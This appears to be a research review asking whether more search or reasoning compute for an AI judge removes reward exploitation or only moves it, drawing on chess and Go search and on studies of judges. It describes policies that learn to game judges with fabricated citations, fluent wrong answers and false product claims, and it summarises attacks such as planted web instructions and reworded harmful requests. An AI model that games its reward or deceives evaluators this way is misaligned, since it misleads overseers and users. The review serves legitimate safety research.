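# Does Giving a Judge More Search Reduce Reward Exploitation or Only Move It?

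## Judges, reward exploitation and search depth

An AI judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Developers use judges when no program can check the output, such as an essay, a piece of advice, or a solution to a problem without an answer key. Many also use the judge's score as a reward in training, which changes the system being trained, called the policy, in whatever ways earn more reward. Because every judge makes mistakes, some of those changes raise the score without improving the work. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking, and an exploit is an output of a kind that the judge rates far above its true value.

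One possible remedy for reward exploitation is to let the judge compute for longer before it gives a score. Chess and Go programs have long done something similar by combining a quick estimate of who is winning with a search through possible future moves. Their record can help show whether extra computation removes exploitable mistakes or leaves others that the judge still does not reach.

### Training on a judge's scores

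In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. Several recent experiments with judges use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the average score of the outputs for the same prompt from each score and divides the result by the spread of those scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that the reward can also come from a model of human preferences or from a mechanical checker such as a set of unit tests. The algorithm receives only the score, whichever source produced it.

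Suppose a judge scores answers to history questions from 0 to 10, and its scores are right except that it gives high marks to any answer that states an exact date and names an archive, without checking either. An ordinary answer worth 6 gets a 6. An answer with a made-up date and archive is worth 3 but gets a 9. At the start, perhaps one answer in fifty is like this. But whenever one appears in a group of eight, it beats the other seven, and the training update makes such answers slightly more common in the next round. After enough rounds, nearly every answer cites an archive, and the average score has risen from about 6 to 9 while the average quality has fallen from about 6 to 3.

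Selection on the score is enough to cause this, even if the policy has no information about the judge. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A judge is also most likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those its makers tuned it on, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards such outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the standard result, due to Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Under hard enough optimisation, the score from an imperfect reward model keeps rising, while the score from a gold-standard judge, a stronger model that stands in for true quality, levels off or drops.

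The same thing happens with language-model judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school arithmetic problems against fixed judges. When the policy and judge each had 1.5 billion parameters, the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, with the rest of the training setup unchanged, accuracy rose to 65%. The exploits in these runs were mostly fluent wrong solutions. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted one that was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Redoing the sum would have revealed the error, so giving the judge more computation looks like a natural way to reduce such exploits.

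### How a game program looks ahead

The quick estimate in a game program comes from its evaluation function, which rates a position without looking ahead. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) builds a simple one that counts 100 points for a pawn, 310 for a knight, 320 for a bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen, adjusts slightly for where the pieces stand, and subtracts Black's total from White's. In one position where White can checkmate on the next move, this crude function returns −55, slightly worse for White, because Black has more pieces near the centre.

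Search makes up for part of this. In another invented position, material is level and White is to move. The program looks two plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), so it considers each White move and each Black reply before applying the evaluation function.

| White's move | Estimate straight after it | Estimates after Black's replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a knight that a pawn guards | +310 | −590 (pawn takes queen), +310 | −590 |
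| Rook takes a pawn | +100 | 0 (Black wins a pawn elsewhere), +100 | 0 |
| Bishop goes to a better square | +20 | +20, +35 | +20 |

Black picks the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest number in its row. White picks the highest of those, +20, and moves the bishop. This rule for passing values back up the tree is called minimax. A program that searched only one ply would have taken the knight, which scores +310 at that depth, and lost its queen.

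The +20 is still only an estimate. If Black can trap the bishop four moves later, a two-ply search misses it. Programs cannot avoid this by searching to the end of the game, because the number of positions grows too quickly. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, which makes 1,225 positions after two plies and about 1.8 billion after six. Alpha-beta search skips branches that cannot change the result, and in Klein's test it cut the positions examined from 46,828 to 9,050. This lets programs search deeper, but they must still stop at some point, called the horizon, and rely on the evaluation function there. The horizon effect is the tendency of trouble to end up just beyond that point.

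The strongest Go programs use a different procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, and so does AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its evaluation function is a neural network that returns two things for a position: an estimate of the result and a probability for each possible move. The search grows its tree one position at a time. It walks down from the current position until it reaches a new one, has the network evaluate that, and folds the estimate into the running averages of every position on the way. At each step of the walk, in the version that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the program picks the move with the highest value of

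V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here x is the position being considered, c is the position the move leads to, V̄(c) is the average estimate so far for c and everything below it, π(c) is the network's probability for the move, S is the number of positions already examined from a given position onward, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high network probability but have had little search so far. The signs reverse on the opponent's turns. The search budget is set in visits, the number of positions examined per move, just as a minimax budget is set in plies. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or picks one at random in proportion to its visits. The search is very selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, examined 70 million. The network guides the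 search as well as evaluating positions, so a reply to which it gives a tiny probability may get few visits or none.

### More compute for a judge

Search depth has no exact counterpart for a judge reading an essay, because the judge has no list of legal replies to work through. A judge can use more computation on a verdict in four main ways, some of which resemble looking ahead more than others. In a game, each extra ply adds the opponent's reply, which the first estimate did not include. The test for each method is whether it gives the judge comparable new information.

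Voting, in which a judge answers the same question several times and its scores are summed or the majority verdict is taken, mostly does not reduce reward exploitation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) uses up to 32 samples and adds a second model that keeps the better half of them. A vote cancels random errors, but *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges rank responses by how closely they follow instructions, found that the gains level off after seven samples. An error that most of the samples share survives however many are taken, and using different judges helps less than one would hope. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied judges that, at a strict setting, rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in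 the training set. Those judges scored answers too low, but errors in the policy's favour persist in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy on its own verdicts and showed its wrong answers to judges from three model families. Even when all three judges had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed.

Longer reasoning is harder to classify, because the extra text can work through the problem afresh or elaborate on a first impression. Reasoning effort is the amount of text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that a model writes to itself before it answers. Some models have a setting for it, which *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) raises from low to medium while keeping the prompt the same. Reasoning does help on test sets. In *IF-RewardBench*, switching off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its rank correlation with the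 correct order from 0.42 to 0.28 when it judged single constraints. Zhou's experiment separates fresh work from elaboration. The judge still accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the solution before judging it. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view. The task was school arithmetic, which the judge could nearly always solve, and the method helps less on tasks the judge cannot solve.

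Tools give a judge new facts. The judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes code, runs it and revises its reasoning based on the result. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes a judge that inspects a programming project at intermediate stages, for instance by checking whether the code compiles. In one comparison, its verdicts differed from the human majority 0.3% of the time, against 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. Using tools this way is close to looking ahead, but only for what the tool can check, and a compiler can't check whether the program is the one the customer wanted.

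Simulating consequences before rating comes closest to search in chess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. For example, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When a language model simulated the purchase and what the customer then found out before the customer gave a rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. As in chess, the lookahead stops at some point and the judge rates the situation reached there. The method also depends on a simulator to predict consequences, whereas a chess program can use the rules of the game.

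### The exploitation gap

Let J_c(x) be the score that a judge gives to output x when it spends an amount of compute c, and let V(x) be the true quality of x on the same scale. The exploitation gap is the largest average excess of score over quality that a policy with a given training budget can reach:

G(c) = max over reachable policies of the average of J_c(x) − V(x).

Exploitation is removed if G(c) falls as c grows, and relocated if G(c) stays about the same because a new exploit of similar size replaces the one that closed. In the history example, the gap at low compute is 9 − 3 = 6. Suppose the judge now looks up every date, so that answers with made-up archives score 3. If the policy can then gain at most one point, through flattery, the gap has fallen from 6 to 1 and most of the exploitation has been removed. If the policy instead gives answers too vague to contain any dates, which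 are worth 3 but score 9, the gap is still 6 and the exploitation has been relocated. Results in between are possible, and probably common.

Zhou measures a closely related quantity, the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If accuracy is A, the gap equals (1 − A) times the acceptance rate on wrong answers, minus A times the rejection rate on right ones, so it can't exceed 1 − A. This limit is much lower for a policy that already gets most answers right. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the gap reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.80.

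In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would win against that player than under perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute it for Go, and an opponent trained to beat one particular program gives only a lower bound, as Wang and colleagues point out. Training a policy against a judge likewise gives only a lower bound on the gap. A small gap at the end of a run may mean that the judge is sound, or that this policy failed to find an exploit that another would. Experiments substitute an answer key or a gold-standard judge for V, and a gold-standard judge can itself be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned strong gold-standard scores with adversarial outputs.

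A lower error rate on a fixed test set does not show whether extra search has removed reward exploitation or only moved it. The error rate is an average over outputs collected beforehand, whereas the gap is a maximum over outputs that a policy can learn to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that good predictions on a reward model's training data do not guarantee good predictions on the different data that the optimised policy generates. If the history judge makes ten mistakes on a hundred test answers and extra compute corrects nine of them, the policy may still learn to exploit the tenth.

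A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policies trained with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models of varying accuracy and treated each in turn as the ground truth for the others. More accurate models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 under reinforcement learning, but models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself a test set for reward models, calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. The result that most challenges choosing a judge by its test score comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three training runs, but exploited the model it was derived from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only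 one of three.

### Three views and what divides them

One view is that deeper search removes exploitable errors because it corrects mistakes in the judge's initial assessment. Another is that search only moves the errors, because it has to stop somewhere and a policy optimized against the judge will find the errors beyond that point. A third is that search can add errors, because a judge that considers more cases has more chances to be wrong, and its worst mistakes may carry through to the final score.

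Much of the disagreement is over whether the remaining errors come from searching too shallowly. The lost queen in the table did, and one extra ply fixed it. With a blind spot, the evaluation is wrong about a whole class of cases, so examining more of those cases doesn't reveal the error. The removal view requires most exploits to be errors that deeper search can fix, as it did with the queen.

A judge with more compute may do better against outputs that policies wrote for a weaker version of it. It may then lose that advantage once an adaptive adversary, a policy that keeps training against the current version, has had time to respond. The gap as defined above accounts for that response, but many published measurements do not.

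Blocking a judge's largest exploit lowers total exploitation if the judge has only a few exploits and they differ greatly in size. If it has many of about the same size, blocking one mostly changes which of the others the policy learns.

The last point of dispute is whether findings from games apply to judging language. Chess has exact rules, an undisputed final result and an opponent whose replies the program can list. Judging an essay has none of these, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. Search might help a judge less when it cannot list the replies, or the exploits that trained opponents find in Go programs might have no counterpart in language.

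## The view that deeper search removes exploitable errors

Search replaces part of the evaluation function's guess with what actually follows. Once a program has examined the move in which a pawn takes its queen, the good score it gave the position before the capture no longer matters. On the removal view, extra computation should do the same for a judge. The judge in the history example rewards made-up archives, perhaps because answers that name an archive are usually careful ones. A judge that looks up the archive doesn't need that rule of thumb, so the exploit fails for every answer that names a made-up archive, however the policy words it.

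Some search results also hold at any greater depth. If a six-ply search finds a forced checkmate, an eight-ply search of the same position will find it too, because the extra plies give the defender no new way out. A refutation that ends in an estimate is less secure. A side that loses its queen within six plies may have a mating attack two plies later, and a deeper search would then correctly overturn the refutation.

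Minimax also limits the effect of errors in the evaluation function. If the function is never wrong by more than ε at the positions where the search stops, the value passed back to the current position is also wrong by at most ε, at any search depth. This is because changing each of several numbers by at most ε changes their maximum or minimum by at most ε. Deeper search lowers the limit when later positions are easier to evaluate than earlier ones, as they often are once the attacks are over and most of the pieces have been captured. It does not lower the limit if the search still ends in positions of a kind that the function gets badly wrong.

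Endgame tablebases are the extreme case, in which ε is zero. A tablebase is a database that lists the result under perfect play for every chess position with a given small set of pieces. Programs build one backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as a loss for the side to move. They then mark as a win every position with a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss every position in which all moves lead to a win for the opponent. They repeat these two steps until no new position gets a mark, and the remaining positions are draws. By 2005 these tables covered all endings with up to six pieces, counting the kings, and they now cover seven. An opponent could train for years against a program that plays from a tablebase and never score more than perfect play allows, so the exploitation gap is zero.

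A chess game starts with thirty-two pieces, though, and nobody expects chess to be fully solved soon. The removal view therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes from searches that stop long before the end of the game.

### Playing strength and depth

Ken Thompson measured this by having Belle, then the computer world chess champion, play matches against itself with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. In his first experiment, published in 1982, Belle played 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, and each extra ply added an average of 246 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. A second experiment, with Joe Condon, covered 300 games at four to nine plies and found a gain of 217 Elo points per ply. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer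 and colleagues, 1997) reports that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent generally scores about 80% of the points. In Othello and checkers, by contrast, each extra ply had added less than the one before.

These matches were short, only twenty games each in Belle's case. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports an experiment large enough to test whether the gains shrink, in which the commercial program Fritz 6 played more than 17,000 games against itself. He calculates that such a test needs at least 1,000 games per match, and concludes that none of the earlier experiments could settle the question.

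| Depths in plies | Deeper side won | Drew | Lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

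If the gains from each extra ply can be added up, Fritz at twelve plies was about 880 rating points stronger than at five, enough to score more than 99% against it. Supporters of the removal view can even read the shrinking gains as evidence for it, because two players who make few mistakes mostly draw, and an extra ply has fewer mistakes left to punish. The deeper side's losses are harder to interpret. Fewer mistakes should reduce them, but a smaller advantage should increase them, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

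Another way to look for remaining errors is to count how often searching one ply deeper changes a program's choice of move. Heinz cites a 1997 test in which Crafty searched 347 positions to fourteen plies. From nine plies onwards, each extra ply changed its choice about 15% to 17% of the time. Heinz's program, DarkThought, was still changing its choice in roughly 15% of positions at sixteen plies. Some of those changes must have swapped one good move for another, but the steady rate gives no sign that corrections were becoming less frequent.

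How much a program gains from deeper search also depends on its evaluation function. In 2007 Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns varied with the quality of that function. Search can still add a great deal when the function stays fixed. Alsakka (2026) added Monte Carlo tree search to a small, fixed neural network. The first 800 simulations raised its rating by 286 points, and each doubling after that added about 55 more, with no levelling off by 12,800 simulations.

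These results support the claim that deeper search makes programs better on average. They are weaker evidence about exploits, and the self-play results are the weakest. When Fritz plays Fritz, both sides use the same evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions and neither has any reason to steer the game towards them.

### The most overrated position at each depth

Exploitation depends on a judge's largest errors. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) has a different purpose, but it comes close to measuring how these errors change with search depth. It used Stockfish to evaluate all 960 starting positions of Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. At depth 10 the highest evaluation was +5.89, which would put White almost six pawns ahead before the first move. Such large advantages were artefacts of shallow search and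 disappeared at greater depth. The highest evaluation was about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30, and at depth 40 the leading positions were all close to +0.79.

Suppose a policy chooses which of the 960 positions to submit and receives Stockfish's evaluation as its reward, with the depth-40 evaluation standing in for true quality. Against a depth-10 judge, the policy learns to submit position 702 and receives a reward of 5.89 pawns. No position is worth much more than 0.79 at depth 40, so at least five pawns of that reward are error. Against a depth-30 judge, it submits position 333 and receives 0.81. That position is worth about 0.5 at depth 40, so the extra search has cut the error to about 0.3 pawns. The mean evaluation over the 960 positions barely depends on depth, so it would hide nearly all of this improvement.

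This is a very clear case of removal, except that the positions at the top kept changing. None of the top three at depth 10 was still among the top three at depth 20 or beyond, and the leading group changed again between 30 and 40. When position 333's evaluation fell by about 0.3, other positions took its place with evaluations nearly as high as its old one. This is what relocation would look like on a small scale, unless the new leaders really are worth +0.79, which only a still deeper search could establish. The imaginary policy also had only 960 outputs to choose from. A policy that writes essays has vastly more, so it is more likely to have one that the judge overrates at any depth.

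### Contradictions in a superhuman program

In most chess positions, nobody knows the true value, and a deeper search only approximates it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoid this problem by using pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program rates the two differently, at least one rating is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

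They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program like AlphaZero that plays far better than any human. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a discrepancy of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. The positions without pawns were synthetic, and the rest came from master games. Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation.

| Check | What should leave the value unchanged | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
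|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns or castling rights | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Playing the move that Leela rates best | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Exchanging the set-ups of White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate dropped to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

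Searching more made Leela more consistent. On the recommended-move check, discrepancies over 0.25 affected 11.2% of tested positions when Leela examined a single position, 0.5% when it examined 100, and 0.03% when it examined 3,200. But increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a discrepancy counts as a failure.

Fluri and colleagues note that failures and search form nearly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. This means that the failure rate F follows a power law,

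F(n) = k · n^(−b),

where n is the number of positions examined and k and b are constants. If eight times the search divides failures by r, then b = ln r / ln 8. For r = 3 this gives an exponent of about 0.53, and for r = 6.6 about 0.91. A tenfold cut in failures takes 10^(1/b) times the search, which is about 78 times at the lower exponent and 13 times at the higher one. The lower exponent belongs to discrepancies over 0.05 and the higher one to those over 0.25. So the larger errors, which would be worth most to an opponent, disappeared faster. The removal view can fairly count that in its favour, though the figures behind the higher exponent, 0.2% and 0.03%, are heavily rounded. A power law also never reaches zero, so on this trend there is no search budget at which the failures end.

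A comparison within Stockfish suggests that search can make up for a poor evaluation function. Version 15.1 could run with either a neural network or an older function that experts wrote by hand. To match Leela's strength, the older function needed about 4.1 million positions per evaluation, while the network needed 81,000. At those settings, the older function gave discrepancies over 0.5 on 0.4% of the transformed boards, compared with 1.8% for the network. When Fluri and colleagues cut the older function's search to 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 6.9%. The extra search helped less on the recommended-move check, where the older function's rate was 1.2% with 81,000 positions and 0.2% with 4.1 million.

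These rates come from positions that were not selected to produce errors. Fluri and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest contradictions, makes small changes to them and repeats. Against Leela with 1,600 positions per evaluation, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. In the first run, 0.09% of positions had discrepancies over 0.75, compared with 0.01% under random sampling. A second run found a discrepancy greater than 1, larger than any in the random sample. The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling because it selects for large ones.

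If the exponents above also held for board transformations, Leela would need between 11 and 64 times as much search to offset a ninefold increase in failures. The genetic algorithm is simple and examined only 50,000 positions per run. Fluri and colleagues also ran it at a single search budget, so we cannot tell from their results whether more search reduces the failures an adversary can find as quickly as it reduces those in a random sample.

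A program can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. For example, it passes if it misjudges a position and its mirror image by the same amount. Blind spots can easily have this form, so the falling failure rates may overstate how much error search has removed.

### Language models that reason for longer

Fluri and colleagues applied similar checks to forecasts by language models. GPT-4's probabilities that an event would and would not happen should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. When the prompt targeted this inconsistency by telling the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together, the rate fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions whose answer changed by more than 0.2 when the question was reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on a check based on Bayes' rule did not decrease.

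General reasoning that isn't aimed at a particular flaw might do better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025). They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini tasks in which an attacker controlled part of the input, and varied how long the models reasoned. They did not train the models to resist the attacks. The setup resembles judging, where a policy writes the text that its judge reads. Zaremba and colleagues also compare the models to judges who apply a law that somebody else has written.

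Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In the math tasks, the model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked passage. The attacker used that passage to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another task, the model looked for a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. Other tasks involved following an OpenAI rule, refusing harmful requests and classifying images.

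| Attack | Adapts to the model under attack? | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt | No | On mathematics, success tends to zero |
| Instructions planted in a web page | No | Success reaches zero in most settings |
| A second language model that retries up to 25 times, with feedback | Yes | Success falls on mathematics, but hardly changes on harmful requests |
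| Input vectors tuned by gradient descent | Yes | Success falls on nearly all tasks, but enough vectors still work |
| Images altered to fool other models | No | Accuracy rises a little |

When the many-example attack was used on mathematics, its success rate at any fixed length tended to zero as the models reasoned more, although longer attacks took more reasoning to defeat. This is the strongest evidence outside games that deeper search removes exploitable errors, and later experiments reproduced the gain on open models. Zaremba and colleagues also tried 35 known attacks on 60 harmful requests and scored the models on the worst tenth of their responses to each request. This score, which is closer to a worst case than an average would be, also improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

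On some tasks, however, the attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning grew, then less often at higher settings. An attack meant to make the model give seven times the right answer can only succeed if the model can find the right answer, and with very little reasoning it could not.

The harmful requests are a more serious exception. The attacking model usually found a way to reword the request without its bad purpose, and the target then gave information that could be harmless or harmful depending on the reader. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules and a mismatch with the automatic grader, rather than to a failure to reason. That diagnosis seems fair, but it leaves a problem for anyone who trains a policy on a judge's scores, because more reasoning helps a judge apply a standard but cannot supply a missing one. Criteria for a good essay or good advice are at least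 as vague as rules about harmful information, and a policy gains from any vagueness it happens to find.

An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One attack persuaded the models, especially o1-mini, to reason less, which removed the protection. In most settings, attacks also succeeded more often than usual when a model reasoned for unusually long. Harder cases might explain part of that, but Zaremba and colleagues describe models stuck in unproductive loops.

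Their test with human attackers bears most directly on whether deeper search removes exploitable errors or only moves them. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. At each level they continued until they had 20 prompts that worked. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

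| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Longer reasoning made exploits harder to find but did not eliminate them. It blocked many attacks that people had written for other reasoning levels, but attackers still found 20 new ones at the highest level, where they needed about twice as many attempts as at the lowest.

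### When the model misreads its input

Longer reasoning helped least with images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that the attack success rate on altered images against OpenAI's model fell only from 46% to 39%, even at the longest reasoning shown. They argue that this is because reasoning can't correct a false description of its subject.

In one of their examples, three image models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose a label from each description, once with little reasoning and once with much. The ordinary image model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" both times. A model with some protection described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" both times. The best-protected model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude got the answer wrong with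 little reasoning but right with much.

The protection came from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that an attack has already altered. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. They tested this with a much stronger attack, which used the model's internals to adjust an image step by step until the model named the wrong shape, colour or texture. As a crude way of adding computation, they included an instruction that opposed the attacker's goal and repeated it up to five times. The attack on the unprotected model took 6.2 steps on average without the instruction and 7.4 with five repetitions. For the best-protected model, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2. A lightly protected model gained little against this attack, but when the attacker could change each pixel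 only a quarter as much, the average rose from 18.8 to 27.2, with wide margins of error.

The kind of attack that succeeded also changed. The attacker could make an unprotected model call a football a cube by adding noise that left the ball looking round, but it had to make the ball look like a cube to fool the best-protected model. The instruction forced it to make the cube more convincing. Similarly, a judge's exploitable errors would be fully removed if a policy could raise its score only by writing something closer to a good answer.

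The results with ordinary reasoning are less clear-cut. On 200 altered images, writing out a description before answering raised the unprotected model's accuracy from 38% to 44.5% and the lightly protected model's from 56% to 65.5%. McDonald and colleagues count only the second gain as significant, but the two gains are close for so few images. Two larger unprotected models provide better evidence that reasoning helps little without the protection. One of them, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, improved only from 27% to 27.5% on the altered images, though it had gained five points on clean ones. A third experiment used a model trained to reason at length, and thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it significantly only after McDonald and colleagues had retrained the part that processes images.

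A judge that misreads a kind of output will reason from the misreading however long it continues, which limits how many errors deeper search can remove. Training the judge on such outputs can make the extra reasoning useful. But the developer then needs examples of the exploit, or of something close to it, so exploits that nobody has found yet remain a problem.

### An adversary that trains in response

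The removal view still lacks evidence that a judge's gains from more compute last when a policy trains on that judge's scores. The attackers described so far had few chances to adapt. OpenAI's attacking model had 25 attempts and the image attack had 100 steps, whereas a policy in training produces many thousands of scored outputs.

The human attackers needed twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level. That may deter someone attacking by hand, but a policy has to stumble on an exploit only a few times before training starts to reinforce it. The exploit then earns reward in every later round, while the developer has to run the judge's longer reasoning on every output it scores. Doubling the time to a first success might therefore delay exploitation without reducing it.

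A proper test would train a new policy against the judge at each level of compute, using the same training budget, and then measure the gap between score and true quality. Each level would need several runs, because a single policy can miss an exploit by luck. If deeper search removes exploitable errors, the gap should shrink as the judge's compute grows, even though each policy has had the chance to look for the remaining errors. Researchers have come closest to this in Go, where they trained opponents against programs and varied the number of search visits.

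## The view that deeper search moves errors past the point where it stops

The view that deeper search moves errors past the point where it stops goes back to Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) studied why the best programs, which then looked about five plies ahead, had hardly improved in five years. He traced many of their blunders to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. He called this interaction the horizon effect.

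Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the argument in full. A chess program cannot account for anything its evaluation function fails to detect in the positions where the search ends. A line of play can therefore score better either by leading to a better position or by delaying something bad until after the search stops, and minimax does not distinguish between the two.

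Berliner divides the effect into a negative and a positive form. In the negative form, the program delays an unavoidable loss until it falls beyond its search depth. In the positive form, it takes a gain too early, or counts one that will not last. In one positive example, White searches five plies and tries to place a knight on a central square, where a Black pawn can immediately drive it away. If White first trades pawns and then rooks, the knight arrives on the fifth ply, and the pawn's reply would be the sixth. The program scores the knight as well placed and makes the pawn trade, which gains nothing. In another example, White can give up a far-advanced pawn for a knight immediately, or make two preparatory bishop moves and turn the pawn into a queen. A three-ply search finds only the exchange for the knight.

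### Losing a pawn and then the bishop

Berliner's main example of the negative form is a trapped bishop, which Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, replays in modern notation, where each square has a letter for its column and a number for its row. White's bishop stands on a4, where a Black pawn on b5 attacks it. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black's other pawn advances from c5 to c4 and traps it. The program searches three plies and then follows any captures until none are left.

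The program calculates that the retreat loses the bishop, so it tries other first moves and finds the pawn push 1.e5, which attacks a Black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays about level. Black does better to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3 on the third ply. Black's next move, the pawn advance to c4, is not a capture, so the program never examines it and scores the line as if White had given up a pawn to save the bishop.

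After 1.e5 and Black's capture, the threat remains. The program finds that it can give up a rook for Black's bishop on d7 and retreat after Black recaptures, which again pushes the pawn advance beyond its search depth. The material count below uses the piece values from Klein's evaluation function and assumes that White eventually gets one pawn for the bishop.

| White's plan | Count where the search stops | Count once the bishop has gone |
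|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss of the bishop | −220 | −220 |
| Push the pawn, then retreat | −100 | −320 |
| Push the pawn, give rook for bishop, then retreat | −280 | −500 |

At each step, the program chooses the best move by its own count. Once the pawn is gone, accepting the loss of the bishop would leave White at −320, so −280 looks like an improvement. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

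A program with a short horizon would make some mistakes even if it picked among lines at random, but it would seldom choose exactly the delay that hides a loss. It does so because it compares thousands of lines and keeps the one with the highest score. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, explained this in reply to a question from McCracken, in *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?* (1995). If line i has true value v_i and the evaluation at its end is off by e_i, the program picks the line with the largest

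v_i + e_i.

An exhaustive search finds a large evaluation error as easily as a large true value. Minimax counteracts this on the opponent's turns by choosing the reply that scores worst for the searching side, but a forcing move leaves few replies to choose from. Hyatt (2006), who co-wrote the former world champion program Cray Blitz, said on a computer-chess forum that most horizon-effect moves are checks and captures, which force a reply.

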